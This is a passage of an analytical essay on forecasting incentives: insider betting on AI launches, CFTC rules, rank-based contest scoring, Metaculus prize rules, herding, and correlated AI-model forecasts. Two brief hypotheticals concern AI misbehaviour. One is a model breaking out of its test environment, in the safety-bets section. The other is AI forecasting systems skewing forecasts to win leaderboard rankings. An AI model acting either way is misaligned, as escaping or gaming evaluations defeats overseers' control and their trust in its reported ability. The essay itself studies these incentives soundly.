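Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has praised the site for giving people a financial incentive to reveal information, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Macey and Enriques make this argument more carefully. A prediction market produces only a forecast, whereas a stock market raises money for companies and stores people's savings, so a rule that keeps knowledgeable people out of a prediction market damages the only thing it produces. They would let people trade on any information they obtained lawfully. They do not defend employees who break a promise of confidentiality, though they consider catching such employees less urgent in prediction markets than in the stock market.

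The evidence that insiders make prices more accurate is mixed. In the hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize was announced, the price of the eventual winner's contract rose from below 2% to above 70%, possibly because of a leak. But bets on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made about $485,000 from a stake of $38,533 at an average price of 7.4 cents, apparently without moving the price much. Gómez-Cram and colleagues attribute most of Polymarket's accuracy to skilled traders who use public information and make up about 3% of accounts. If they are right, markets would lose little accuracy by excluding people who breach a duty by trading.

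Accurate odds also have limited value when the secret is about to come out. Anyone who read the odds on OpenAI's browser correctly learned of the launch at most two days early. An insider who learned of a failed research programme a year before the public could reveal much more by trading, but would have to wait longer to be paid.

Other traders may withdraw if they expect to face insiders. Suppose a dealer offers to buy and sell a contract with a 50% chance of paying $1. A share m of the orders comes from insiders who know the outcome, and the rest are equally likely to be purchases or sales. After a purchase, the chance that the event will happen is (1 + m)/2, and after a sale it is (1 − m)/2. To break even, the dealer must sell at the first figure, in dollars, and buy at the second, so the gap is m. If insiders place 10% of the orders, the dealer sells at 55 cents and buys at 45. A researcher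 who has studied the question and puts the chance at 53% has no reason to trade, because that estimate falls between the two prices.

Insiders make up 0.2% of volume across Polymarket, which by this measure would hardly affect prices, but their share may be much larger in a contract on one company's launch. Macey and Enriques reply that a casual bettor who leaves loses only some entertainment, but forecasts may also get worse, since by their own account casual bettors' losses pay skilled traders to study questions.

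Insider trading also weakens companies' control over their secrets. In the 1960s, insiders at the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur bought its shares after a huge ore discovery, which risked alerting landowners before the company had finished buying land. A jump in the price of a contract on a model's release date could similarly prompt a rival to launch first. Macey and Enriques think this harm is mostly absent from prediction markets, but they make an exception for contracts on particular corporate events, which may deserve the same scrutiny as trading in shares. Contracts on AI launches fall under that exception, so the general case for leniency is weakest for them.

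Employees who can bet against their employer may gain from its delays and failures. They could also postpone telling colleagues about a problem until they had finished placing their bets. Macey and Enriques point out that such bets might sometimes help, because employees with most of their wealth tied to one company can be too cautious, and a bet against it insures them. This is a better argument for letting a company approve particular hedges than for letting staff choose them in secret. Where staff can affect the result as well as foresee it, Macey and Enriques would usually bar exchanges from listing the contract. That would probably remove many contracts on release dates and much of what AI employees could profitably bet on.

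### Bets on safety secrets

The public might gain more from inside knowledge of dangers than from inside knowledge of launch dates. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI company reports a serious safety incident by the end of the year. An employee who has seen a model break out of its test environment buys Yes, and the price rises from 10 to 25 cents. Officials who follow the market now have a reason to ask questions, but they have learned only that somebody was willing to buy. They don't know which model was involved, what it did or whether it is still running, and the buyer may have been trying to manipulate the price. A whistleblower can give them documents and answer their questions.

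The employee who holds the bet also gains if the incident becomes public, and so has some reason to help expose it, but only after buying at a low price. A colleague who bet No gains if the company conceals the incident, and that colleague may be the one who decides whether to report it. A sudden rise in the price of a contract on a security breach could also alert attackers to a weakness. Macey and Enriques accept that leaks can justify restricting a contract when disclosing that kind of event would be exceptionally harmful.

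Trading lets an employee profit without giving a name or persuading a regulator to act. But it offers little protection, since OpenAI identified its employee and prosecutors say they have identified the owner of the AlphaRaccoon account. The reward also depends on how much other people have bet, which may be very little in a market on an obscure safety question. US financial regulators already pay some whistleblowers a share of the penalties that result from their tips. A similar reward for AI safety would pay employees for the evidence itself, and they would not need anyone to bet against. Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic without providing such evidence, but people could at least question Coxon and consider the motives behind the warning.

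### Law, exchange rules and company policies

In the US, the CFTC's Rule 180.1, in force since 2011, prohibits fraud, including trading on important confidential information in breach of a duty. Knowing more than others does not by itself make a trade illegal. An outsider may bet on a launch date worked out from public job advertisements, but an employee who reads the date in an internal memo generally may not.

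On 25 February 2026 the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory confirming that trading on prediction markets may break the law if the trader can influence the event or breaches a duty of confidence, such as one owed to an employer, according to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026). The advisory discussed two people Kalshi had already punished, a political candidate who bet on their own race and an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. The candidate had to pay $2,246.36, including $246.36 in profit, and was suspended for five years, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026).

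Larger cases followed, including the CFTC's first insider-trading complaint over event contracts, filed in April against Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier accused of using classified information to bet on Maduro's capture. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty to the parallel criminal charges. A separate provision of the Commodity Exchange Act limits federal employees' use of information from their jobs, and it applies to officials who learn that the government is about to restrict an AI model.

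The CFTC has since tightened its record-keeping rules to require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should help investigators link accounts on regulated exchanges such as Kalshi to traders' employers, but it may help much less with accounts on Polymarket's offshore site.

Kalshi and Polymarket both changed their rules in early 2026 to bar employees from trading contracts tied to their employers. 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026) reports that Kalshi also began asking traders in some sensitive markets about their jobs and opened a channel for tips. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first quarter of 2026. Kalshi's staff compare traders' names with public lists of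 paid campaign workers. AI companies publish no such lists, so Kalshi has to rely on social media, employment records and what traders tell it.

Some company policies address such trading more directly than others. OpenAI forbids staff to use its confidential information for personal gain and explicitly names prediction markets. Google requires employees to certify that they understand its confidentiality and ethics policies, and prosecutors say Spagnuolo did so. In a filing, Apple set out restrictions on employees' use of prediction markets, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). The exchanges ban people from betting on their own employer, and this applies to Anthropic's employees whatever the company's internal rules. The ban does not obviously stop an Anthropic employee from betting on an OpenAI launch after hearing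 about it from a friend at OpenAI, although the law might if the friend broke a duty by sharing the information.

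## Prizes and leaderboards that reward something other than accuracy

A forecaster with no shares, no secrets and no power over the event can still gain by misreporting if a contest rewards rank. Most contests add up scores and give money or a title to whoever ranks first, instead of paying each person according to their own score.

### A prize for first place

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an AI company has a 70% chance of releasing a model by June, and the forecaster with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten report 70%, they tie and each gets a tenth of the prize. If nine report 70% and the tenth reports 75%, the tenth wins the whole prize if the release happens, which they all consider 70% likely. The misreport worsens the tenth forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.0025 but makes the expected prize seven times as large. Even a report of 65% would triple the expected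 prize, because the tenth forecaster would then win alone if the model wasn't released by June.

The other nine can reason the same way. A report of 76% beats 75%, and so on up to 100%. Once enough people report 100%, a forecaster can gain by switching to 0%, because fewer rivals would share the prize if the release doesn't happen. The reports stop changing when seven forecasters report 100% and three report 0%, since each then expects a tenth of the prize and nobody gains by switching. The average of the ten reports is still 70%, but the median, which is what Metaculus normally shows, is 100%.

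Real forecasters have different beliefs and usually care about their scores as well as the prize. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who each want a good score and a bonus for beating the other. In this model, a forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0% or 100% than they actually believe.

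An honest forecaster may have no chance of winning. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice's forecast is exactly right, but she can win only by reporting more than 90% or less than 10%.

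Some winners have said openly that they chose their forecasts to win a prize. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, that asked for the probability of each result in a college basketball tournament. Landgraf modelled the games and the rivals' likely entries, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", according to an interview quoted in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method used by the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who divided the chance that a set of predictions would be right by the number of competitors likely to make similar ones.

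### How many questions it takes

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* answers this objection by saying that its contest scoring is "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions. This reasoning is sound within limits. A skilled forecaster's lead grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the typical gain from luck grows only with the square root of that number.

To see how fast this works, suppose the ten forecasters enter a longer contest with independent questions. They all believe each event has a 70% chance of happening, but the tenth always reports 75%. The tenth then wins if more than 72.5% of the events happen.

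| Questions in the contest | Chance that the 75% forecaster wins alone | Expected share from honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% |
| 10 | 38% | 10% |
| 100 | 30% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 10% |

The five-point exaggeration stops improving a forecaster's chance of winning somewhere above 500 questions. Smaller exaggerations still help in longer contests, and a forecaster who always reported 71% would win about 35% of thousand-question contests. Adding questions therefore reduces the distortion without quite removing it. The example is an extreme case, because the nine rivals are identical and a tiny difference is enough to beat them all. In a contest between people of varied skill, a one-point exaggeration would seldom decide the winner.

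Sempere and Lawsen simulated more realistic contests. In one, a forecaster who knew the true odds competed against 30 ordinary rivals on five questions with numerical answers. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest, 16.2% when distorting one answer and 17.3% when distorting two. With about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less. But in a larger simulation with 100 forecasters and 30 questions, the forecaster who knew the true odds reached the top five about 10% of the time, while forecasters whose answers strayed somewhat from the truth did so about 15% of the time.

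The Metaculus Cup, a general contest with a $5,000 prize, lasts four months and adds about four questions a week, or roughly 70 in all. That many questions should be enough to discourage crude exaggeration, provided they are independent.

Questions about AI are often not independent. Whether a model beats a benchmark, a company's revenue doubles and a government passes a new law may all depend on how good the next generation of models is. Paleka and colleagues use a simple example to show how this affects a contest. A hidden coin flip decides whether every event in the contest has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. An honest forecaster, who can't see the coin, reports 50% for every event. One gambler always reports two-thirds and another always reports one-third.

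| Forecaster | Expected logarithmic score per question (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Gambler who guessed the coin correctly | −0.64 |
| Honest forecaster | −0.69 |
| Gambler who guessed wrongly | −0.87 |

One of the gamblers always has the better expected score, and adding questions only makes the honest forecaster's defeat more certain.

Paleka and colleagues wrote about tests of AI forecasting systems, which developers also rank by score. Suppose a developer tests a system on events from 2025 while limiting it to what people knew in September 2024. The system may have the best chance of ranking first if it assumes a particular winner of the US presidential election and fits every other forecast to that guess. This can happen without anyone planning it. If many systems lean different ways without good reason, the winner will probably be one whose lean happened to be right, and its score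 will overstate its ability. In 2025 it was unclear whether AI systems did this, partly because their forecasts on related questions were not very consistent. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing each system over several separate periods and from different starting dates, so that a single big event can't decide every test. The same precaution would help with contests in which people forecast AI, although it would take years.

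### How Metaculus divides its prizes

Metaculus scores its tournaments with the Peer score, which is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and those of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100. A positive score means the forecaster did better than the others on average. Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores and divided the prize money among those with a positive sum, in proportion to the square of that sum.

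Metaculus' squared rule divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, which announced the rule, gives the example of a $1,000 pool in which forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 receive $762, $190 and $48. Under the previous rules, a single person had sometimes taken more than 90% of the money. Metaculus also considered prizes in simple proportion to the total, according to Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring*, but found that everyone would get only a small share. In tests on past tournaments, the squared rule gave the best forecaster 21% of the pool on average and the top ten 73%, compared with 41% and 61% under the previous rules.

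Nobody's prize now jumps because they finished a fraction of a point ahead, so the trick of reporting 75% among nine people at 70% no longer wins everything. But squaring still rewards risk. If a forecaster's total has a mean of M and a standard deviation of D, the expected value of its square is

M² + D².

A forecaster can therefore gain by making their total more variable, even if the mean falls somewhat. Suppose someone averages 10 points per question, with a standard deviation of 40 points, and the questions are independent. The D² term makes up 62% of the expected square after 10 questions, 19% after 70 and less than 2% after 1,000. If one hidden cause drives all the questions, D grows as fast as M and the reward for risk doesn't shrink. Forecasters have another reason to gamble because the rules don't penalize negative totals.

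Metaculus gives less weight to questions it judges highly correlated with others in the same tournament. That works for an obvious group, such as the same question asked with five different deadlines. The right weights would be much harder to find for 40 questions that all depend partly on the speed of AI progress. Nobody seems to have measured how much these incentives have changed actual AI forecasts.

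### A flaw in Good Judgment Open's average

When Sempere and Lawsen examined Good Judgment Open in 2021, the site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question stayed open. They proved that this can reward exaggeration when an early close could mean only one answer. For example, a question on whether a leader will leave office by a given date can close early only if the leader leaves.

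Take a question due to run for 52 weeks, on an event that has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week and no chance of happening later. A forecaster reports x for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0%. If the event happens, the question closes and those two weeks make up the whole score, (1 − x)². If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of the score. The expected score is

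0.1 × (1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x²,

which is lowest, and so best, when x is 74%. An honest report of 10% has an expected score of 0.081, against 0.026 for a report of 74%. The incentive gets stronger as the early period gets shorter. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and none afterwards, the best first-day report is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen printed 99.86% for this case, but their own formula gives 88%.)

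The remedy is to set the weight of each day in advance. Metaculus does this by scoring every day between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero. In the 52-week example, the first two weeks then count for 2/52 of the score whether or not the event happens, and the best report is 10%. Impatient forecasters may still favour early outcomes, but the scoring rule no longer gives them a reason to.

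Sempere and Lawsen pointed to a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which early forecasts were suspiciously high. They doubted that anyone had exaggerated on purpose. People who learn from their scores can gradually start forecasting in whatever way the scores reward.

The flaw may also have made extremising, which pushes a crowd's average closer to 0% or 100%, look more accurate than it is. Good Judgment's researchers used extremising to win a forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency. In one of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the time a question is open and no chance after that. Raising the forecast from 60% to 75% improves the flawed score from 0.168 to 0.150 but worsens an ordinary Brier score from 0.240 to 0.2625. Sempere and Lawsen guessed that the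 flaw had a small effect on the published findings about extremising.

Good Judgment said that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it with the agency during the competition, but that the other participants had voted against fixing it. Its professional superforecasters worked on a separate platform with a proper scoring rule. The public site may have changed its scoring since 2021, but high early numbers in the site's older forecasts on questions such as "Will this company release a model by December?" warrant caution.

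### Skipped questions, withheld information and false accounts

Ranking people by their average Brier score gives good forecasters a reason to avoid uncertain questions, where their help would be most useful. A forecaster with an average of 0.09 will worsen it by reporting any probability between 30% and 70%, whatever happens. Even if the event goes their way, a report of 30% or 70% scores 0.09, and anything closer to 50% scores worse. They should also expect a worse average after answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly.

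Comparing each forecaster with the crowd changes which questions are worth skipping. If the crowd's forecast is 5% and a forecaster knows the event won't happen, the forecaster can beat the crowd by only 0.0025, which would lower a good average lead. Metaculus has largely solved this by adding up Peer scores instead of averaging them and giving zero for a skipped question, so a forecaster who expects to beat the others by any margin gains by answering. That includes people who copy the community prediction, which is one reason Metaculus hides it at the start of many tournament questions.

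Forecasters still have an incentive to keep information private after the change, because a Peer score falls when rivals improve. Metaculus ran into this problem with Forecasting AI Progress, an AI tournament with a $50,000 prize. After a disappointing first round, the organisers required every participant to publish at least three comments in later rounds, but such a rule can't make people include their best evidence. One of the site's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with money at stake, after realising that sharing wasn't in their interest. Nine of the top ten had commented on between 0.7% and 21% of the questions they forecast, and the other on 60%.

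People can also profit from spreading false information. In 2017 a group called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. A political scientist who investigated thought the main aim was probably to fool the press and betting profits were secondary. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen knew of no urgent problem of this kind on forecasting platforms and thought small prizes might be the reason. Someone could easily forge a leak of an AI model's test results, and it would be hard to disprove for a few days.

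One solution is to pay forecasters partly for the accuracy of the crowd's combined forecast, so that they gain by sharing information with one another. Sempere and Lawsen point out that this works only if the organiser pays for scores directly, because dividing a fixed pool makes forecasters rivals again. Few funders want to pay for scores directly, however, because they would not know the tournament's cost in advance.

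People can also raise a relative score by making bad forecasts from fake accounts. Suppose 20 people all give 90% to an event that then happens, giving each a Peer score of zero. If one of them had also entered 50% from five fake accounts, all 20 would have scored about +12. The cheat gains no advantage over the other 19, so the method works best on questions that the cheat's main competitors have skipped. Metaculus' current formula allows this, so the only protection is to find and remove the accounts.

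A second account also helps a gambler. In the hidden-coin contest, a person could predict heads from one account and tails from the other. Under Metaculus' prize rule, they would win money on the correct account and lose nothing on the other.

### Drawing the winner by lottery

Jens Witkowski and four colleagues proved in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that if the reports and outcomes fully determine a contest's winner, honesty cannot always be strictly better than misreporting. Such a contest has a finite number of possible winners, but each forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth. The paper's solution is to draw the winner at random, giving forecasters with better scores a higher chance of winning.

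Let each of n entrants have a score S equal to 1 minus their Brier score, so that higher is better. An entrant's chance of winning a question is

1/n + (1/n) × (own S − average S of the others).

The chances always add up to 1. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) introduced the idea of measuring each person against the others' average and used it to set payments.

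Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe enter a contest on one event. Ben reports 60%, Chloe reports 90%, and Ana believes 70%. Ana's chance of winning is

1/3 + (1/3) × (Ana's S − average of Ben's S and Chloe's S).

Ana can't affect the last term, so the only way to improve the odds is to raise Ana's own expected score. The Brier score is proper, so the best report is 70%.

| Ana's report | Chance if the top score wins | Chance in the lottery |
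|---|---|---|
| 55% | 30% | 33.4% |
| 70% (honest) | 0% | 34.2% |
| 95% | 70% | 32.1% |

Of these reports, the honest one is Ana's worst choice when the top score wins and her best choice in the lottery. It remains her best choice in the lottery even if she thinks Ben or Chloe knows more, because the lottery only subtracts their scores from hers.

The drawback is that luck matters much more. With n entrants, no one's chance of winning on a single question can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster facing 99 hopeless ones would win at most 2% of the time. To give skill more influence, the contest can hold one draw for each question and award the prize to whoever wins the most draws. Forecasters then have an incentive to report honestly only if they regard the questions as unrelated, which is again a doubtful assumption for questions about AI.

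It also takes a great many questions. By the original analysis, reliably picking a near-best forecaster from 100 entrants could take on the order of a million. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to n log n, not n² log n. They also found a different method for which it grows only with log n. Their method makes an entrant's chance of winning proportional to

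e^(η × total S),

where η is a small number that the organiser chooses. A low η keeps forecasters close to honesty, because a report more than 4η away from a person's belief always lowers their chance of winning.

By their formulas, the following numbers of questions are enough to give a 95% chance of picking, from 100 entrants, someone within 0.1 Brier points of the best.

| Method | Questions |
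|---|---|
| Top total wins, if everyone were honest | 1,520 |
| Frongillo and colleagues' weighted draw | 166,000 |
| One lottery per question | 444,000 |

These guarantees cover the worst case, and an ordinary contest might need far fewer questions, but the Metaculus Cup has about 70. The figure of 166,000 assumes η is 0.0025, at which no forecaster gains by straying more than one percentage point from their belief. At that setting, someone who scored 0.05 better than a rival on each of 70 questions would have odds of winning less than 1% better than the rival's. Raising η to 0.025 would make those odds about 9% better, but would loosen the limit on misreporting to ten percentage points. Frongillo and colleagues have shown that a contest with enough questions can keep forecasters approximately honest and still pick a good one, but this is not much help to the organiser of a short tournament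 on AI.

Awarding the money by lottery also doesn't address reputational incentives. The title of superforecaster may be worth more to a forecaster's career than a share of $5,000. Forecasters who enter several contests can advertise only the ones that went well. Sempere and Lawsen suggested keeping winners anonymous, though they accepted that organisers might then have to offer larger prizes to make up for the lost prestige.

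## Following the visible crowd

Forecasters competing for first place have a reason to make forecasts that differ from the crowd's, but others herd, moving their forecasts closer to the crowd's than their evidence warrants. Some movement toward the crowd is usually right, because other people know things the forecaster doesn't.

### How far a forecaster should move

Take a researcher whose own evidence points to general AI in 2040 and who sees a crowd forecast of 2030. Suppose evidence like the researcher's has a typical error (standard deviation) of six years, the crowd's forecast has one of three years, and the two errors are unrelated. The best estimate weights each source by one over its squared error, so the researcher's own evidence should get a weight of

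w = (1/6²) / (1/6² + 1/3²) = 0.2.

The best forecast is therefore 2030 + 0.2 × 10, or 2032. A researcher who reports 2032 has learned from the crowd, but one who reports 2031 has given their own evidence only half the weight it deserves. In practice, nobody knows how reliable the crowd is on general AI, so a researcher could defend 2031 as modesty.

Honest learning can still make the crowd's average worse. Suppose 100 researchers have independent evidence of this quality, all of them know the public forecast of 2030, and the true date is 2033. Their private evidence averages close to 2033, with a typical error of 0.6 years. Each researcher makes the best possible forecast by giving their own evidence a weight of 0.2. But averaging their forecasts counts the public forecast 100 times, so the result is about 2030.6.

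### Reputation and cascades

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers and ignore their own information. The key assumption, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding*, is that able people see parts of the same truth while less able people see unrelated noise. Agreement is then a sign of ability, and bad luck can mislead able people at the same time.

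Suppose half of all forecasters are able. The able ones all see the same evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time, and the others might as well toss a coin. An employer who compares two forecasters, and assumes that both are honest, should put the chance that one of them is able at:

| | Colleague agreed | Colleague disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast was right | 64% | 47% |
| Forecast was wrong | 53% | 20% |

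In this example, a forecaster's reputation suffers less from being wrong along with others than from being the only one who is right, so whoever speaks second has a strong reason to agree with the first. Over many forecasts the employer could learn who is accurate, but a forecast of when general AI will arrive resolves only once, perhaps after the forecaster has retired.

Information cascades can occur even if nobody cares about reputation. Suppose people say in turn whether they expect general AI by 2035, and each has private evidence that is right two-thirds of the time. If the first two say yes, the third should say yes too, even with evidence pointing the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand people can agree based on the evidence of only two. If people follow their own private evidence whenever the evidence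 for yes and no is evenly balanced, the group settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time. A majority vote among 101 people who answered privately would be wrong far less than 1% of the time.

People in a cascade report what they believe, so they are not herding in the strict sense, but the crowd still loses their evidence. Reporting probabilities prevents some of this loss, because a forecaster with weak contrary evidence can move from 70% to 65%, whereas a yes or no answer would hide that evidence. Cascades are therefore a greater danger for public declarations about AI than for forecasting platforms.

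### Judged on reputation or on rank

Scharfstein and Stein's argument depends on able people having related evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, found that concern for reputation can distort forecasts even when they don't. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) explain the mechanism in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*.

Suppose the researcher honestly reports 2032. An employer who knows the crowd's forecast of 2030 can work backwards and infer that the researcher's own evidence pointed to 2040. The researcher expects the true date to be about 2032, so they expect that evidence to look about eight years off. Their reputation would benefit if the employer thought the evidence had pointed to 2032. To give that impression, the researcher would have to report 2030 + 0.2 × 2, or 2030.4. This report gives the researcher's evidence a weight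 of 0.04, the square of the honest weight of 0.2.

An employer who understands this temptation will stop taking precise dates at face value. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasters can then credibly convey only the direction of their evidence ("later than most people think"), not its strength. Their forecasts are vague but no longer shaded towards the common view, so readers shouldn't automatically correct for herding by moving an expert's date away from the consensus.

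Contests instead lead forecasters to exaggerate their differences from the crowd. Marinovic and colleagues combined the incentives to follow the crowd and to stand out from it in one model, and found that forecasters are honest only if the two exactly balance. The same AI researcher might therefore shift a forecast toward the crowd when speaking to an employer and away from it in a tournament.

### Copying the community prediction

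On a platform that adds up scores relative to other users, someone who knows nothing about a question can gain by copying the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen proved that copying the average forecast beats skipping the question unless every forecast is identical. For example, if four users give 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%, a fifth does better by copying their average of 40% than by skipping the question.

| | Average Brier score of the four | Copier's score |
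|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.385 | 0.360 |
| Event does not happen | 0.185 | 0.160 |

The copier does better by 0.025 whatever the outcome, and this margin always equals the variance of the other forecasts. Copiers therefore gain the most on questions where people disagree most, which probably include many about AI.

The proof requires an average, but Metaculus shows a median, and someone who copies the median can score worse than the other users do on average. If three users say 10%, two say 90% and the event happens, the copier scores 0.81 while the others average 0.49 (lower is better). Over many questions, copying still works well. One of the two researchers, then a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought in 2021 that a new user who mindlessly copied the median could reach the top 100 within a few months. When Metaculus introduced new scores in 2023, its staff conceded that constant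 copying would still earn a high Baseline score, which compares forecasts with chance.

Sempere and Lawsen argue that copying makes the crowd slow to respond to news, because people too lazy to form an opinion are also too lazy to update it. Suppose 60 of 100 users copied a forecast of 30% and never came back. A new model then raises the right probability to 60%, and the other 40 users all update. The plain average rises only to 42%, and the plain median stays at 30%.

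Metaculus now has two protections against this. First, it gives recent forecasts more weight, so on a question with n forecasters, roughly √n new or updated forecasts can change the community prediction substantially. For the general AI question, with about 1,900 forecasters, that is about 44. The community prediction therefore responds faster, but a few dozen coordinated users could also move it. Second, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*, forecasts expire by default after 10% of a question's lifetime unless the user renews them. On a 20-year question, an abandoned forecast would still count for two years.

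### What platform records show

The best experiment on hiding other people's forecasts concerns company earnings, not AI. For *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) worked with Estimize, a site where users forecast earnings per share. In 2015 they hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users and matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by someone who could see the others. Blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was more accurate for 62 of 103 earnings reports. A simple sign test gives about a 2% chance of at least that many wins by luck, although Da and Huang report a much smaller figure.

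A crowd's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Seeing the crowd reduced the average squared error, but it reduced the variance by more, so the crowd's squared error rose.

In a pilot covering 13 companies, users who had forecast blind could revise their forecasts once they had seen everyone else's. The average of the original forecasts was more accurate for ten companies, and the revised average was more accurate for two. The original average's ten wins totaled only 3.2 cents per share, the same as its two losses, which came mostly from one company, Gilead. The pilot is therefore better evidence of a frequent advantage for blind forecasts than of a large one.

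Estimize switched to blind forecasting, which hides other users' forecasts, in November 2015. Its average forecast beat Wall Street's 56.7% of the time before the experiments and 64.1% of the time in the year after the switch. For companies with more than 30 forecasts, the rate rose only from 62.4% to 66.7%, which could be chance. Popular AI questions attract hundreds of forecasters, so blind forecasting might help less there. But Estimize's points rewarded bold forecasts, and users of a site without that reward may follow the crowd more.

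Charles Dillon tested for herding on Metaculus in *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, using 626 questions that ran for less than a year. If later users copied the median, the forecasts should bunch together as more people joined, but the middle half of the forecasts covered 22 percentage points when a question had four forecasters and 21 points when it had 32. This makes it unlikely that most users were copying, but the test would not detect a constant minority of copiers, and incoming news could have spread the forecasts out again. A reader who examined the data found that users do favour the exact median, even after allowing for their preference for multiples of five.

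Dillon's questions included some AI milestones, but Dillon reported no separate result for them. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI forecasts made just before and just after the community prediction became visible. The evidence of copying between sites is also weak. Rasooly and Rozzi saw faster recovery in Manifold markets that had a counterpart on Metaculus, but this could be due to chance.

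Shifts after a major model release are even harder to interpret. If forecasts on several sites move to earlier dates in the same week, users may have copied one another, or they may all have tried the new model. The order of the moves doesn't show which happened, because the people who follow AI news most closely would move first in either case. A convincing test needs a change in the displayed number that wasn't caused by news. Rasooly and Rozzi's random trades created such changes, but prices recovered slowly, which could mean that traders took the false prices as evidence or just didn't bother to correct them. A platform could run a cleaner test on its AI questions by showing randomly chosen users last week's community prediction, labelled as such.

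### When forecasters consult the same AI models

Forecasters who never look at the crowd may still make the same mistakes as one another if they ask similar AI models for advice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors, measured as stated probability minus outcome, had pairwise correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

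These correlations overstate how similar the models' judgement is. Two perfect forecasters who both give 50% to every coin toss will have perfectly correlated errors, because they share the luck of the toss. The human crowd's Brier score on the same questions was 0.084, which is a rough upper limit on the error due to unavoidable luck. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. By these figures, luck alone could produce a correlation of about 0.5, and the correlation between the models' errors of judgement was between 0.5 and 0.77, which is still high for products of three competing companies.

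*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of shared luck by comparing models' probabilities directly. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 differed more. On a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, the best team of five forecasts scored about 1.7 points lower without Grok 4, but less than 0.1 lower without GPT-5 or without Gemini. The sample was too small for these figures to be precise, and models can also agree because they have read the same good evidence. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies.

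Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. By February 2023 the community predictions had moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the right answers. After Spiro allowed for that, a model forecast ten points above the crowd's was associated with an extra shift of only 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7.

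This is weak evidence that people ignored AI. Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The three models also came out after February 2023, so nobody could have consulted them in the period Spiro studied. Forecasters now have much better models and more reason to trust them. In finance, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study finding that trading in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, which could happen if traders relied on the same models.

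Similar errors by humans and AI models don't prove that one copied the other. Before ChatGPT launched, Metaculus users overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 percentage points, and the models later overestimated it by the same amount. Spiro suggests that the models learned such biases from human writing. After the launch, users underestimated the chance of technology events by 8 points, but these figures rest on only 16 questions from before the launch and 8 from after.

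### How many independent opinions a crowd contains

Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ. The error variance of their average is

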